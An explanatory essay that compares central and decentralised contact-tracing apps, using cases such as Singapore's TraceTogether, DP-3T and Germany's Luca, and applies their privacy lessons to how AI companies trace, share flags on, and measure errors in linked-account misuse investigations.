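Singapore's TraceTogether app used the central design. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe how such a system works:

1. The server gives each user a permanent pseudonym. From this it generates a series of short-lived codes, which it sends to the user's phone.
2. Phones broadcast their codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive from phones nearby.
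3. If a user tests positive and agrees to help, the phone uploads the codes it has received.
4. The server looks up the pseudonym behind each code and alerts the users whose exposure was close and long enough.

Troncoso and colleagues proposed a decentralised alternative called DP-3T. One version closely resembles the Apple and Google system described earlier, in which each phone checks its own log for patients' codes. Each phone generates its codes from a secret random number called a seed. A patient who agrees to help uploads the seed instead of a list of codes, and every other phone uses it to recreate the codes and look for matches in its log.

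A patient in the central system hands over information about other people. In the decentralised system, patients hand over only their own codes, so the health authority doesn't learn who their contacts are unless those contacts get in touch after an alert.

In the simplest version of DP-3T, the phone calculates a new seed every day:

today's seed = H(yesterday's seed)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone turns each seed into enough codes for one day, or 96 if it changes code every 15 minutes. A patient who publishes Monday's seed lets everyone calculate the codes for Monday and the days after it, but not for Sunday. The phone then picks a new seed, so nobody can use the old one to follow the patient afterward.

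The published seed also shows that all those codes came from one phone. Someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could use it to reconstruct some of the patient's movements. A second version of DP-3T prevents this by using a new seed for every code. It also lets patients leave out times they would rather keep private, but phones must download more data. Apple and Google's system uses a new seed each day, which puts it between the two versions.

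| Who is looking | Central design | Decentralised design |
|---|---|---|
| Health authority | Can see which pseudonyms each patient met | Sees patients' codes but not their contacts |
| Stranger with a Bluetooth receiver | Needs dummy accounts to identify patients | Can record codes and check them against the published list |
| Someone who seizes a phone | Finds few of the phone's own codes, because it erases them after use | Can recover about two weeks of the phone's own codes |

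Vaudenay (2020) concludes in *Centralized or Decentralized?* that central designs endanger the anonymity of every user, especially if the authority is malicious, while decentralised ones endanger the anonymity of diagnosed people. In a decentralised system, a hotel could record the codes from arriving guests' phones and later find out which guests had tested positive. The hotel could do this undetected, whereas the operator of a central server can audit how people use it. Vaudenay finds neither design acceptably private and considers the choice between them subjective.

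### What health authorities gave up

The main argument for a central design is that the authority can learn from the data it holds. *Transforming a Pandemic Tool Into a Public Health Asset* notes that central systems let health agencies track contacts of contacts and events where one person infected many others.

White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health?*, argue that a central server could also have made alerts faster by letting users report symptoms immediately instead of waiting for a test. Many of those reports would have been wrong, but the server could have tracked whether each person's contacts fell ill. If none did, the report was probably false, and the server could release the contacts from quarantine early. A decentralised app can't do this because nobody follows the contacts over time.

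So a system that collects more information about innocent people can sometimes clear them sooner. But the NHS app's later results suggest that this check would often have told the authorities little. The app sent about four alerts per patient, and about 6% of the people alerted went on to report a positive test. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance that none of a truly infected person's contacts would report one is:

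0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.78

Nearly four in five true reports would therefore have looked false. The check would work much better for someone with fifty contacts.

Troncoso and colleagues deliberately left out research data, pointing out that records of which phones were close together can't show who infected whom. Science also lost less than it might have. Although the NHS app used Apple and Google's system, Kendall and colleagues could estimate how many cases it had averted from anonymised, combined data, and Ferretti and colleagues could measure the risk of 7 million contacts. The authorities lacked a map of who had met whom, which would have helped with backward tracing.

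According to White and van Basshuysen, Apple and Google limited governments' choice by supporting only decentralised apps, and Britain gave up its centralised app after failing to solve the technical problems without the companies' help. *Blind-sided by privacy?* criticises the two companies' new role in health policy, but it also describes experts who thought that good design could protect both privacy and public health.

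White and van Basshuysen compare the designs by multiplying the probability of each kind of breach by its severity. They cite a survey in which users worried more about other people discovering their infection than about the government knowing their contacts. The survey is a fair reason not to treat decentralised apps as harmless. But a snooping hotel has to install equipment and break the rules, while a government may be able to use its own database just by applying an existing law.

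### When the police wanted the records

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the Singaporean minister in charge of TraceTogether, said the government would use its data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a junior minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Their power came from the Criminal Procedure Code, which covers data of any kind. The next day Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of that law when he made the promise, according to the news site Mothership (2021).

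On 8 January, the government acknowledged its error and promised a new law in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) describes the law, which let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and causing death. An official who misused the data could face a fine of S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The government would have to delete the data after the pandemic. These limits applied regardless of any other law, so the Criminal Procedure Code could no longer override them.

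Balakrishnan argued that it would be unreasonable to put TraceTogether data out of the police's reach when lives were at stake (Fortune, 2021). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the police had asked for the data only once, after a murder in May 2020, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app (MHA, 2021). The home affairs minister confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022) that the police hadn't used it in any investigation since. By February 2024 the government had deleted all the personal data except the records related to that murder, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (MDDI, 2024).

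In Germany the police obtained contact data even though the law forbade it. The Luca app recorded when people entered and left restaurants and other venues. The venue and the local health department both had to consent to unlocking those records, and only the department could then read them, to trace infections. In November 2021 a man had a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors persuaded the health department to release the restaurant's data and contacted 21 possible witnesses, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). The department reportedly simulated an infection to unlock the data. The prosecutor's office later admitted there had been "no legal basis" for the request, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022).

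Luca's makers said they routinely refused such requests, but that didn't help here because the people authorised to unlock the data agreed to do so. A decentralised app would have had no list of customers to release, although the police could still have examined the phones of people they already suspected.

### What happened to trust

The Singaporean disclosure upset people but didn't stop them from using the app. Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, surveyed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. Software rated the words people used to describe their concerns as most negative in January 2021. When asked about data security in January and February, people mentioned the Criminal Procedure Code in about a sixth of the phrases the researchers counted. Yet by mid-February more than 80% of younger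 respondents and more than 90% of older ones were using TraceTogether.

In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and more than 390,000 joined. Balakrishnan took this as a sign that Singaporeans trusted both the system and the police. But by then people had to use TraceTogether to enter restaurants, workplaces and shopping malls, so the number who joined is weak evidence of trust, and the number who left may be too. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports 1,155 requests to leave among 4.9 million users by the end of April.

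*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 674 TraceTogether users twice. Those who trusted the government more at the start had fewer privacy concerns later and saw more benefit in the programme. In 12 follow-up interviews, worry about other uses of the data was most closely tied to how open people thought the government was. Both results suggest that a company should explain every use of its data before anyone discovers it, though neither proves that the police disclosure reduced trust.

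Some German politicians told people to delete Luca after the Mainz case. The Bavarian government let its contract with the app's makers run out in April 2022. It cited an assessment of the app's usefulness, so the police affair may not have been the reason.

An AI company's customers can usually leave more easily than Singaporeans could. Some who stay may no longer discuss their health or their employer's business. The operators of a misuse ring use false names anyway, so they would probably tolerate more surveillance than honest customers would.

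### Inside one AI company

An AI company can't use a decentralised design to trace its own accounts, because the model runs on servers the company controls or rents, and the company already has the account records and often the conversations. It can only limit what its staff look at, for how long, and what they do with the results.

Those limits also affect people who have never opened an account. When Anthropic investigated the distillation campaigns described earlier, it found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had been sending it their own users' conversations. In September 2026 it reported that this traffic, in at least a dozen languages, contained names, email addresses, company data and other sensitive information about hundreds of people. Many of these people had come through routing services, which let customers use several companies' models in one place.

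One engineer thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi and gave it internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. An employee of another Chinese company gave the full specifications of a flagship AI programme to what seemed to be DeepSeek. Another user, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The records were about one person, who may never have used an AI model.

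The three AI developers caused this exposure, and Anthropic says their conduct probably broke privacy laws and their own terms of service. But Anthropic's staff then had to examine some of the traffic to understand the campaigns, which exposed it further. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations its staff read or what happened to the passwords.

#### Metadata before content

Investigators can reduce this exposure by starting with metadata, such as payment details and the timing of requests, and reading conversations only when they need to. Anthropic already uses metadata to look for proxy accounts. Suppose a trace reaches 1,000 accounts with 50 conversations each. If billing records clear 900 of the accounts, and software picks the five most relevant conversations from each of the other 100, investigators read 500 conversations instead of 50,000.

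Metadata can still reveal private details, such as that someone uses a legal advice app every night or that two people share a home. Troncoso and colleagues warn that people in a graph of contacts are easy to identify even if it contains only pseudonyms, because someone can match its shape to a graph with names.

Software can also look for patterns without showing anyone the conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude summarises conversations, groups similar ones and gives staff only the general topics. Clio helped reveal a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Summaries can still leak private details. They can also miss important ones, so an investigator would need to check the original conversations before banning anyone.

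#### Access and audit

The Mainz case shows that access controls that depend on two people agreeing can fail. A second approver protects users only if that person is free to refuse and doesn't share the investigators' goals. A company could have its privacy team approve requests to read conversations, and could log every search with the investigator's name and reason. An auditor could then check a random sample of searches, including those that found nothing, because otherwise nobody would examine the cases in which staff had looked only at innocent people.

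#### Purpose

Investigators also tend to find new uses for data. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. In the same report, the company says researchers accidentally reveal secrets valuable for defence, and that this information could help policymakers or, in extreme cases, the police.

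A customer who accepts that Anthropic checks for misuse hasn't necessarily agreed to become a source of intelligence, even though it may be right to warn a government about dangerous virus research. Singapore's list of seven offences suggests a way to set limits. A company could publish a short list of the dangers for which it will use conversations outside a misuse case, and report how often it has done so.

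#### Retention

A company can't exempt its data from the law the way Singapore's parliament could exempt TraceTogether's data from the Criminal Procedure Code. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The order covered people who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until that September. Deleting data early protects users from later demands, but a court order may prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete.

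TraceTogether devices deleted their data after 25 days, and DP-3T proposed 14. Those periods suited an infection, but an AI company has to consider how long rings operate and how long users have to appeal. If it deletes the evidence after 30 days and a user appeals in the third month, it may have deleted what would have cleared them. It could delete the conversations of accounts it has cleared and keep those of suspended accounts in a restricted archive until the appeal period ends.

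### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes several of these choices legal duties. A company must have a specific purpose for using personal data, use no more than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary. Troncoso and colleagues take this to mean that designers must consider whether a system could do the same job with less data. An AI company could be breaking the law if it reads conversations when billing records would have been enough.

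The regulation can allow tracing without a person's consent, because fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest. The company must still show that the processing is necessary and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. That is easier to show for an account that shares a payment card with a fraud ring than for one that shares only a mobile provider's IP address with it.

The GDPR usually requires a company that obtains people's data indirectly to tell them within a month, so Anthropic might owe a notice to any relayed users the regulation covers. The regulation makes exceptions when a notice would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of the processing, and Anthropic could plausibly claim both during an investigation. The second exception is harder to claim once the company has closed the accounts and published a report. But Anthropic may have only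 a person's name from a pasted document, and it would be odd to collect more information about someone just to notify them.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing a personal chatbot account may not qualify, but losing an account that someone needs to run their business might. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An AI company that sends fraud scores to other companies might therefore share responsibility for the bans that follow.

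### Contracts that forbid keeping conversations

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company agrees not to store their requests or the model's answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, since it protects them from hackers, curious staff and court orders like the one against OpenAI, which didn't cover such customers.

If a trace reaches a customer with zero retention through a shared card, investigators have no past conversations to check to see whether the customer belongs to the ring. This also hurts innocent customers, because their conversations might have cleared them. Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the methods that researchers linked to hostile states have used to evade its controls, and argues that it can't safely offer advanced biology capabilities without retaining some data.

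Software can check each request before deleting it and record only that it blocked something. That works for requests that are dangerous by themselves, but not for distillation, where thousands of harmless-looking requests matter only together. Keeping a count of near-identical prompts might help, though some customers would reasonably object that even a count reveals something.

Alternatively, the customer could keep the conversations. The AI company would store only a hash of each one, which is too short to reveal the text but would no longer match if anyone altered it. If a trace reached the customer, investigators could ask for particular conversations and check them against the hashes. This is the closest a single company could come to the decentralised design. An honest hospital could clear itself by showing a few records, while a ring that refused or claimed to have lost them would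 at least look suspicious. For very dangerous capabilities, a company may still have to refuse zero retention or offer it only to organisations it has vetted.

### Sharing between companies

AI companies have good reason to share information, because someone banned from one service can use the same payment card on another. No company holds every service's records, so companies that share information must again choose between a central and a decentralised design.

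Several arrangements for sharing information about threats already exist. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. An advisory that names companies exposes few individuals, but it doesn't identify which accounts an AI service should examine.

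Anthropic's dating-app case shows how to share more selectively. Anthropic told other AI developers how the studio had used their models, and gave Apple and Google the names under which the studio had published its apps. It made public only some web domains, app names and a network address that it believed the studio controlled. It did not publish the gig workers' details.

The largest published example of sharing is Lantern, a child-protection program run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. It lets companies exchange signals such as email addresses, usernames and keywords connected with child sexual exploitation. In an early trial, Meta used information from the file-storage company Mega to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. In 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's report, companies added about 296,000 signals, bringing the total to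 roughly 1.06 million, and took action against about 102,000 accounts. Those figures don't show how many signals pointed to innocent people. The Tech Coalition tells members to treat a signal as a clue and investigate it under their own rules.

#### Why hashing isn't enough

Hashing email addresses and phone numbers before sharing them, as companies often do, doesn't reliably hide them. The recipient can't reverse a hash, but can hash every possible phone number and see which ones match the list. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a single powerful graphics card can calculate billions of simple hashes a second, so this takes seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but anyone can test the billions that have appeared in data leaks.

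DP-3T could rely on hashes because its codes were random and 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. At 10 billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10²¹ years. Adding a secret number to each phone number before hashing it keeps outsiders from guessing the phone numbers, but the companies must share the secret to compare their lists, so the secret doesn't protect users from either company.

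#### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Vaudenay mentions Epione, a proposed contact-tracing system that used it.

Suppose company A has flagged cards X and Y, and company B has flagged cards Y and Z. They agree on a rule that turns X into 5, Y into 7 and Z into 10. Each company also chooses a secret exponent, 2 for A and 3 for B.

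| Card | On whose list | After the owner's secret power | After both secret powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 25 | 15,625 |
| Y | A | 49 | 117,649 |
| Y | B | 343 | 117,649 |
| Z | B | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A sends B the numbers 25 and 49, and B cubes them. B sends A the numbers 343 and 1,000, and A squares them. The companies then compare the results. Card Y gives 117,649 on both lists because the order of the powers doesn't matter:

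(7²)³ = (7³)² = 117,649

A learns that B has also flagged Y, but not that B has flagged Z. With numbers this small, B could easily work out that 25 is 5 squared. Real systems use enormous secret powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge prime number, so working backwards is impractical.

This version of the method still lets each company learn how long the other's list is. A dishonest company could also put millions of guessed phone numbers on its own list to discover which ones its partner has flagged, so the partners need to limit the lists' length and audit their contents. The method also can't check whether a flag is right or prevent the companies from using the matches for something else. Apple planned to use a form of private set intersection to detect known child abuse images being uploaded to its cloud storage. Critics feared that governments would demand searches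 for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

Even so, companies that want to compare lists of cards or phone numbers would seem to do better starting with this method than with a shared database, because each company would learn only about flagged people already on its own list. The AI companies haven't said whether they use it.

#### How a false flag spreads

An innocent person whom one company flags by mistake could lose accounts at several others. The error may also begin to look like proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a card belongs to a ring are 1 to 1,000, and that a careful company's flag is 20 times as common for ring cards as for innocent ones. Company A flags the card. B copies the flag from A, C copies it from B, and D sees three flags and treats them as independent:

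one flag: 1/1,000 × 20 = 0.02, which is a probability of about 2%

three flags: 1/1,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8, which is a probability of about 89%

The true probability is still 2%, because only A has examined any evidence. If A then sees that the other three have banned the card's owner, it may take those bans as confirmation of its original, mistaken judgment.

Someone could also create a false flag on purpose. Troncoso and colleagues point out that in most central designs, a patient with some technical skill could add another person's code to the list of contacts and trigger an alert. Similarly, an operator who wanted to harm a rival could break an AI company's rules while using the rival's email address, if the company didn't check who owned it.

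Every shared flag should therefore record which company first raised it, when, and on what kind of evidence. D could then see that its three flags all came from one original flag. Each company should treat a flag only as a reason to check its own records, as Lantern's members are supposed to do. Flags should expire unless someone renews them with new evidence. If A clears the card's owner on appeal, it should send the correction to everyone who received the flag, and they should pass it on to anyone they told.

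## How can a company measure its tracing errors?

A company can best measure its tracing errors by checking a random sample of the accounts it has linked. The figures AI companies publish about mistaken bans come mostly from appeals and don't show how often a trace reaches the wrong person.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025:

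1,700 ÷ 52,000 = 3.3% of appeals

1,700 ÷ 1,450,000 = 0.12% of bans

In the next six months, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, according to figures Anthropic (2026) published in July. The table also covers two earlier periods, using numbers from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic's August 2025 update.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
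| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that a company bans. They don't give the share of bans that are wrong either, because a wrongful ban leads to a reversal only if the user appeals and the reviewer agrees:

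reversals = wrongful bans × share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Very different error rates can produce the same number of reversals. With invented values:

14,500 × 20% × 59% = about 1,700

145,000 × 4% × 29% = about 1,700

In the first case 1% of the 1.45 million bans were wrong, and in the second 10% were.

Many wronged users probably don't appeal. Someone who loses a free account can switch to another chatbot in a few minutes. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users of its reasons. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to action, which could put off a nervous but honest customer.

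Throwaway accounts also make the share of reversals look small, since an operator who can easily replace an account has little reason to appeal. If 1.3 million of the 1.45 million bans were of accounts that software opened in bulk, the 1,700 reversals would be 1.1% of the remaining 150,000. But Anthropic doesn't only ban throwaway accounts. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, estimated that rule-breaking customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

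Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many came from links between accounts. The periods may not be comparable either, because the two 2025 reports mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 ones also mention the terms of service and the rules on unsupported regions. The rise in successful appeals, from 3.3% to 10.6%, could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more lenient, or that it now bans people for reasons that are easier to disprove.

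Reviewers can also be wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with social media companies, disagreed with the company in 59% of the cases where it could review the content between April 2025 and March 2026. This shows how far an outsider's judgment can differ from a company's own. Most moderation decisions may still be right, because people are more likely to dispute decisions they think they can overturn.

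Success rates for appeals vary widely between services. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, granted 42% of European users' appeals in the second half of 2025, though those included appeals about individual posts. Anthropic's figure could be lower because its bans are more accurate or because its reviewers are more reluctant to overrule a colleague.

Appeal figures may also miss the largest errors. In June 2026 OpenAI restored access to "incorrectly suspended users" within three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice. OpenAI seems to have restored the accounts in bulk, and a count of successful appeals would leave out accounts restored that way.

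Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that they had appealed the mass suspension too quickly and received a final refusal before the fix. OpenAI's support team replied that the user had been banned a day before the mass suspension and that the case had been reviewed manually. It isn't clear from the exchange who was right. But the team also said it couldn't start a second review after a final decision, so OpenAI is unlikely to learn from appeals when its reviewers make mistakes.

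Overall, OpenAI publishes less about bans than Anthropic does. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. Its European reports cover moderation and complaints, but in the report for 2025 OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count overstates how many people lost access. The report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", where OpenAI describes how it checks its moderators' work and reports a 42% improvement in a content classifier, but gives no error rate for closed accounts.

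### Planting a ring

*A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing* (Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a contact-tracing app in San Sebastián de la Gomera, a town of about 10,000 people in Spain's Canary Islands. In the summer of 2020, the researchers simulated four outbreaks, three in the town centre and one on the ferries to Tenerife. They told 349 people that they were "infected" and gave each a code to enter in the app, as a real patient would. The app then alerted the phones it had recorded nearby.

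Of the 349 people, 213 entered their code. At first the app alerted only about 1.5 contacts for each of them. After the researchers corrected its Bluetooth settings on 15 July, it alerted 6.3, about twice as many as human tracers in Spain typically found. But only about 10% of the people alerted phoned the health line, as they were supposed to. Counting 43 secondary cases, who were better at entering their codes, 64% of the people with codes used them. Multiplying the three steps gives the overall result:

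0.64 × 6.3 × 0.1 = 0.4 calls per simulated infection

By measuring each step separately, the researchers found that the Bluetooth settings needed fixing and that few people made the call. The 10% figure may be too pessimistic because everyone knew the infections weren't real.

The experiment couldn't measure the app's precision or recall because Rodríguez and colleagues knew who was "infected" but had no list of those people's close contacts. They considered 6.3 contacts plausible because surveys find that people have a similar number, but the app could still have alerted some people who weren't close contacts and missed some who were. The app's privacy protections also kept the researchers from matching alerts to individual cases, so they could only divide the total number of alerts by the number of codes.

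An AI company can do better, because it can plant a ring whose every member it knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff open 61 accounts and flag one. Investigators who don't know about the test trace it to 50 accounts, of which 42 belong to the planted ring and eight to real customers:

recall = 42 ÷ 60 = 70%

precision = 42 ÷ 50 = 84%

Someone who knows about the test has to make sure that nobody suspends those eight customers.

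The main weakness of this test is that staff will probably imitate rings the company has already caught, which may make tracing look more accurate than it is. Planted rings are more reliable for finding faulty settings, like the Bluetooth error on La Gomera or the NHS app's alert threshold, which was too high for five weeks.

### Blind review

A company can estimate how many of its linked accounts are innocent by having experienced staff judge a random sample of them again. The reviewers shouldn't know what the original investigator decided or which link led to the account, because they might just agree with the earlier decision. The company should also mix in accounts that no trace has reached, so that reviewers can't assume every account in the sample is suspect.

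Suppose the reviewers examine 200 linked accounts and find that 12 are innocent, an error share of 6%. Another sample of 200 might contain eight or 17 innocent accounts. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. If the company had suspended 10,000 linked accounts, roughly 350 to 1,000 of them would belong to innocent people. A sample of 800 with the same error share would narrow the interval to between 4.6% and 7.9%.

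The interval doesn't allow for mistakes by the reviewers. To measure those, the company can include some accounts whose status it already knows. If the reviewers recognise only 40 of 50 accounts that are certainly innocent, they are probably missing a fifth of the innocent accounts in the main sample too. Assuming they never clear a guilty account, the better estimate is:

12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 innocent accounts, or 7.5%

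Such corrections can be large, as the hand checks of Grab's flagged users showed.

Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell". If another 20 of the 200 accounts have too little evidence either way, between 12 and 32 are innocent, so the error share in the sample is between 6% and 16%. A company that counted every unclear case as guilty would report only the lower figure.

### Tracing from accounts nobody flagged

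An error share is easier to interpret next to a comparison group. Kendall and colleagues compared people alerted by the NHS app with a random person over 16 in England. The alerted users were at least twice as likely to test positive throughout the app's first year, and 26 times as likely at the peak in May 2021. The app's 6% yield would have been useless if alerted users had been no more likely than anyone else to test positive.

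An AI company can make a similar comparison by tracing outward from random unflagged accounts. Suppose its method reports a ring for 400 of 1,000 flagged accounts and for 30 of 1,000 random ones. If chance produces false rings equally often in both groups, up to about 30 of the 400 rings (7.5%) are false.

But flagged accounts are often busier than random ones, and busy accounts resemble one another by chance much more often. So the company should choose unflagged accounts that match the flagged ones in activity, country, account type and network address type. If the method found a ring for 90 of 1,000 matched accounts, up to 90 of the 400 (22.5%) could be false.

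Some of the rings found this way may be real ones the company had missed, which would make the method look worse than it is. The test also involves tracing people nobody suspects of anything, so the privacy precautions described earlier matter here too.

#### Matching areas, and a check on the past

Areas with many users of the NHS app tended to be richer and more rural than others, so they might have had fewer cases even without the app. To account for this, Wymant and colleagues compared each local authority only with neighbours that had a similar number of cases per person before the app's launch. They divided all 338 areas into fifths by this number and treated areas in the same fifth as similar. They tried no other grouping, so they could not choose the one that gave the best result. They also adjusted for income, poverty and how rural each area was.

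The researchers then checked whether app use was linked to the number of cases before the app existed. Across the country as a whole there was a link, which the app couldn't have caused. The link disappeared within each fifth, which suggests that the matching had removed at least some of the differences between areas. In the matched comparison, each additional percentage point of the population using the app was associated with 2.3% fewer cases. An alternative analysis linked greater app use to slightly more cases in the first weeks, so some differences may have remained.

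An AI company could use this design to find out how much misuse its suspensions prevent, which it needs to know before it can set a sensible threshold for them. Suppose it suspends linked accounts in region A but only watches them in region B. The next month it blocks 120 dangerous requests in A and 200 in B, so suspension seems to have prevented 40% of them. But the month before the experiment, the counts were 150 and 200. Region A already had a quarter fewer, so the real reduction is closer to 20%:

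(120 ÷ 200) ÷ (150 ÷ 200) = 0.8

Even 20% could be too high if some operators moved from A to B. The company can reduce this problem by randomly choosing which whole rings to suspend, as long as none of them is too dangerous to leave open.

### Estimating the accounts a trace missed

Blind review can't show how much of a ring a trace missed, because the reviewers see only accounts somebody has already found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, so they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

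Suppose one method of linking accounts, based on payment cards, finds 400 accounts in a ring. A second method, based on the wording of prompts, finds 300, and 240 accounts appear on both lists. The first method found 240 of the second method's 300 accounts, or 80%. If it also found 80% of the whole ring, then:

size of the ring = 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500

accounts found by either method = 400 + 300 − 240 = 460

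combined recall = 460 ÷ 500 = 92%

This works only if the two methods are independent, meaning that an account found by one is no more likely than other ring accounts to be found by the other. In practice they may not be, because a careless operator may reuse both cards and prompts, while a careful one reuses neither.

Suppose the ring really has 800 accounts, of which 300 belong to careful operators and neither method can find them. Among the other 500, the first method finds 80% and the second finds 60%. The lists then contain 400 and 300 accounts, with 240 in common, as before. The company would still calculate a recall of 92%, and it could not tell from the two lists that the true figure is 460 out of 800, or 57.5%.

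The estimate can also be too high if the first method finds mainly paid accounts and the second mainly free ones, because the overlap would then be small. Innocent accounts have the same effect if only one method picks them up. If 40 of the accounts found only through cards were innocent, removing them would reduce the estimated size of the ring from 500 to 450. Investigators should therefore check each list for innocent accounts before estimating the ring's size.

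A tip from another company may provide a more independent list, because it can be based on evidence the AI company doesn't have. If a social network identified 50 accounts in the same ring and the AI company had already found only 30 of them, the AI company's recall would be nearer 60% than 92%. Even 60% could be too high if the social network had also found mostly careless operators.

### What companies could publish

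Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly explained why it doesn't release error rates for linked accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the company has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse, and that the cases it describes are notable rather than typical. Those cases therefore can't show how well its traces usually perform.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that operators could use the results to avoid detection. A company may also worry about lawsuits from people it has wrongly banned, or about being compared unfairly with rivals. OpenAI warns that its European data may not be comparable between services or over time. A company that checks carefully will probably find more errors than one that hardly checks, so publishing honest results could make the more careful company look worse.

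The risk of helping operators depends on how detailed the results are.

| Result | Help to an operator | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts checked, cleared, suspended and restored | Very little | Totals every six months |
| Error share from blind review | Very little | One overall figure with its interval |
| False rings from unflagged accounts | Little | One overall figure |
| Estimated recall | Some, since it shows the odds of escaping | A broad range, after a delay |
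| Errors for each kind of link, and thresholds | A lot | Outside auditors only |

A fraudster who learned that 6% of suspended accounts were innocent still wouldn't know whether investigators had found the ring through a card or a device. But if the company published the error rate for each kind of link, the fraudster could work out which kinds it trusted least. Figures for a small ring could also reveal whether investigators had found all of it, so companies should combine results from many cases before publishing them.

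Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is a weaker reason for secrecy, because the people a company has wronged have the most to gain from the figures. Companies can deal with unfair comparisons by publishing how they chose the sample and how many cases the reviewers couldn't decide.

The European Union's standard reporting form already includes the precision and recall of automated moderation. But figures on how well software judges content are little help in determining whether a shared card or address led to the right person. Companies would need to report linked accounts separately, and an outside auditor should draw the sample of cases to check, because a company that picks its own can leave out the cases it's least sure about.
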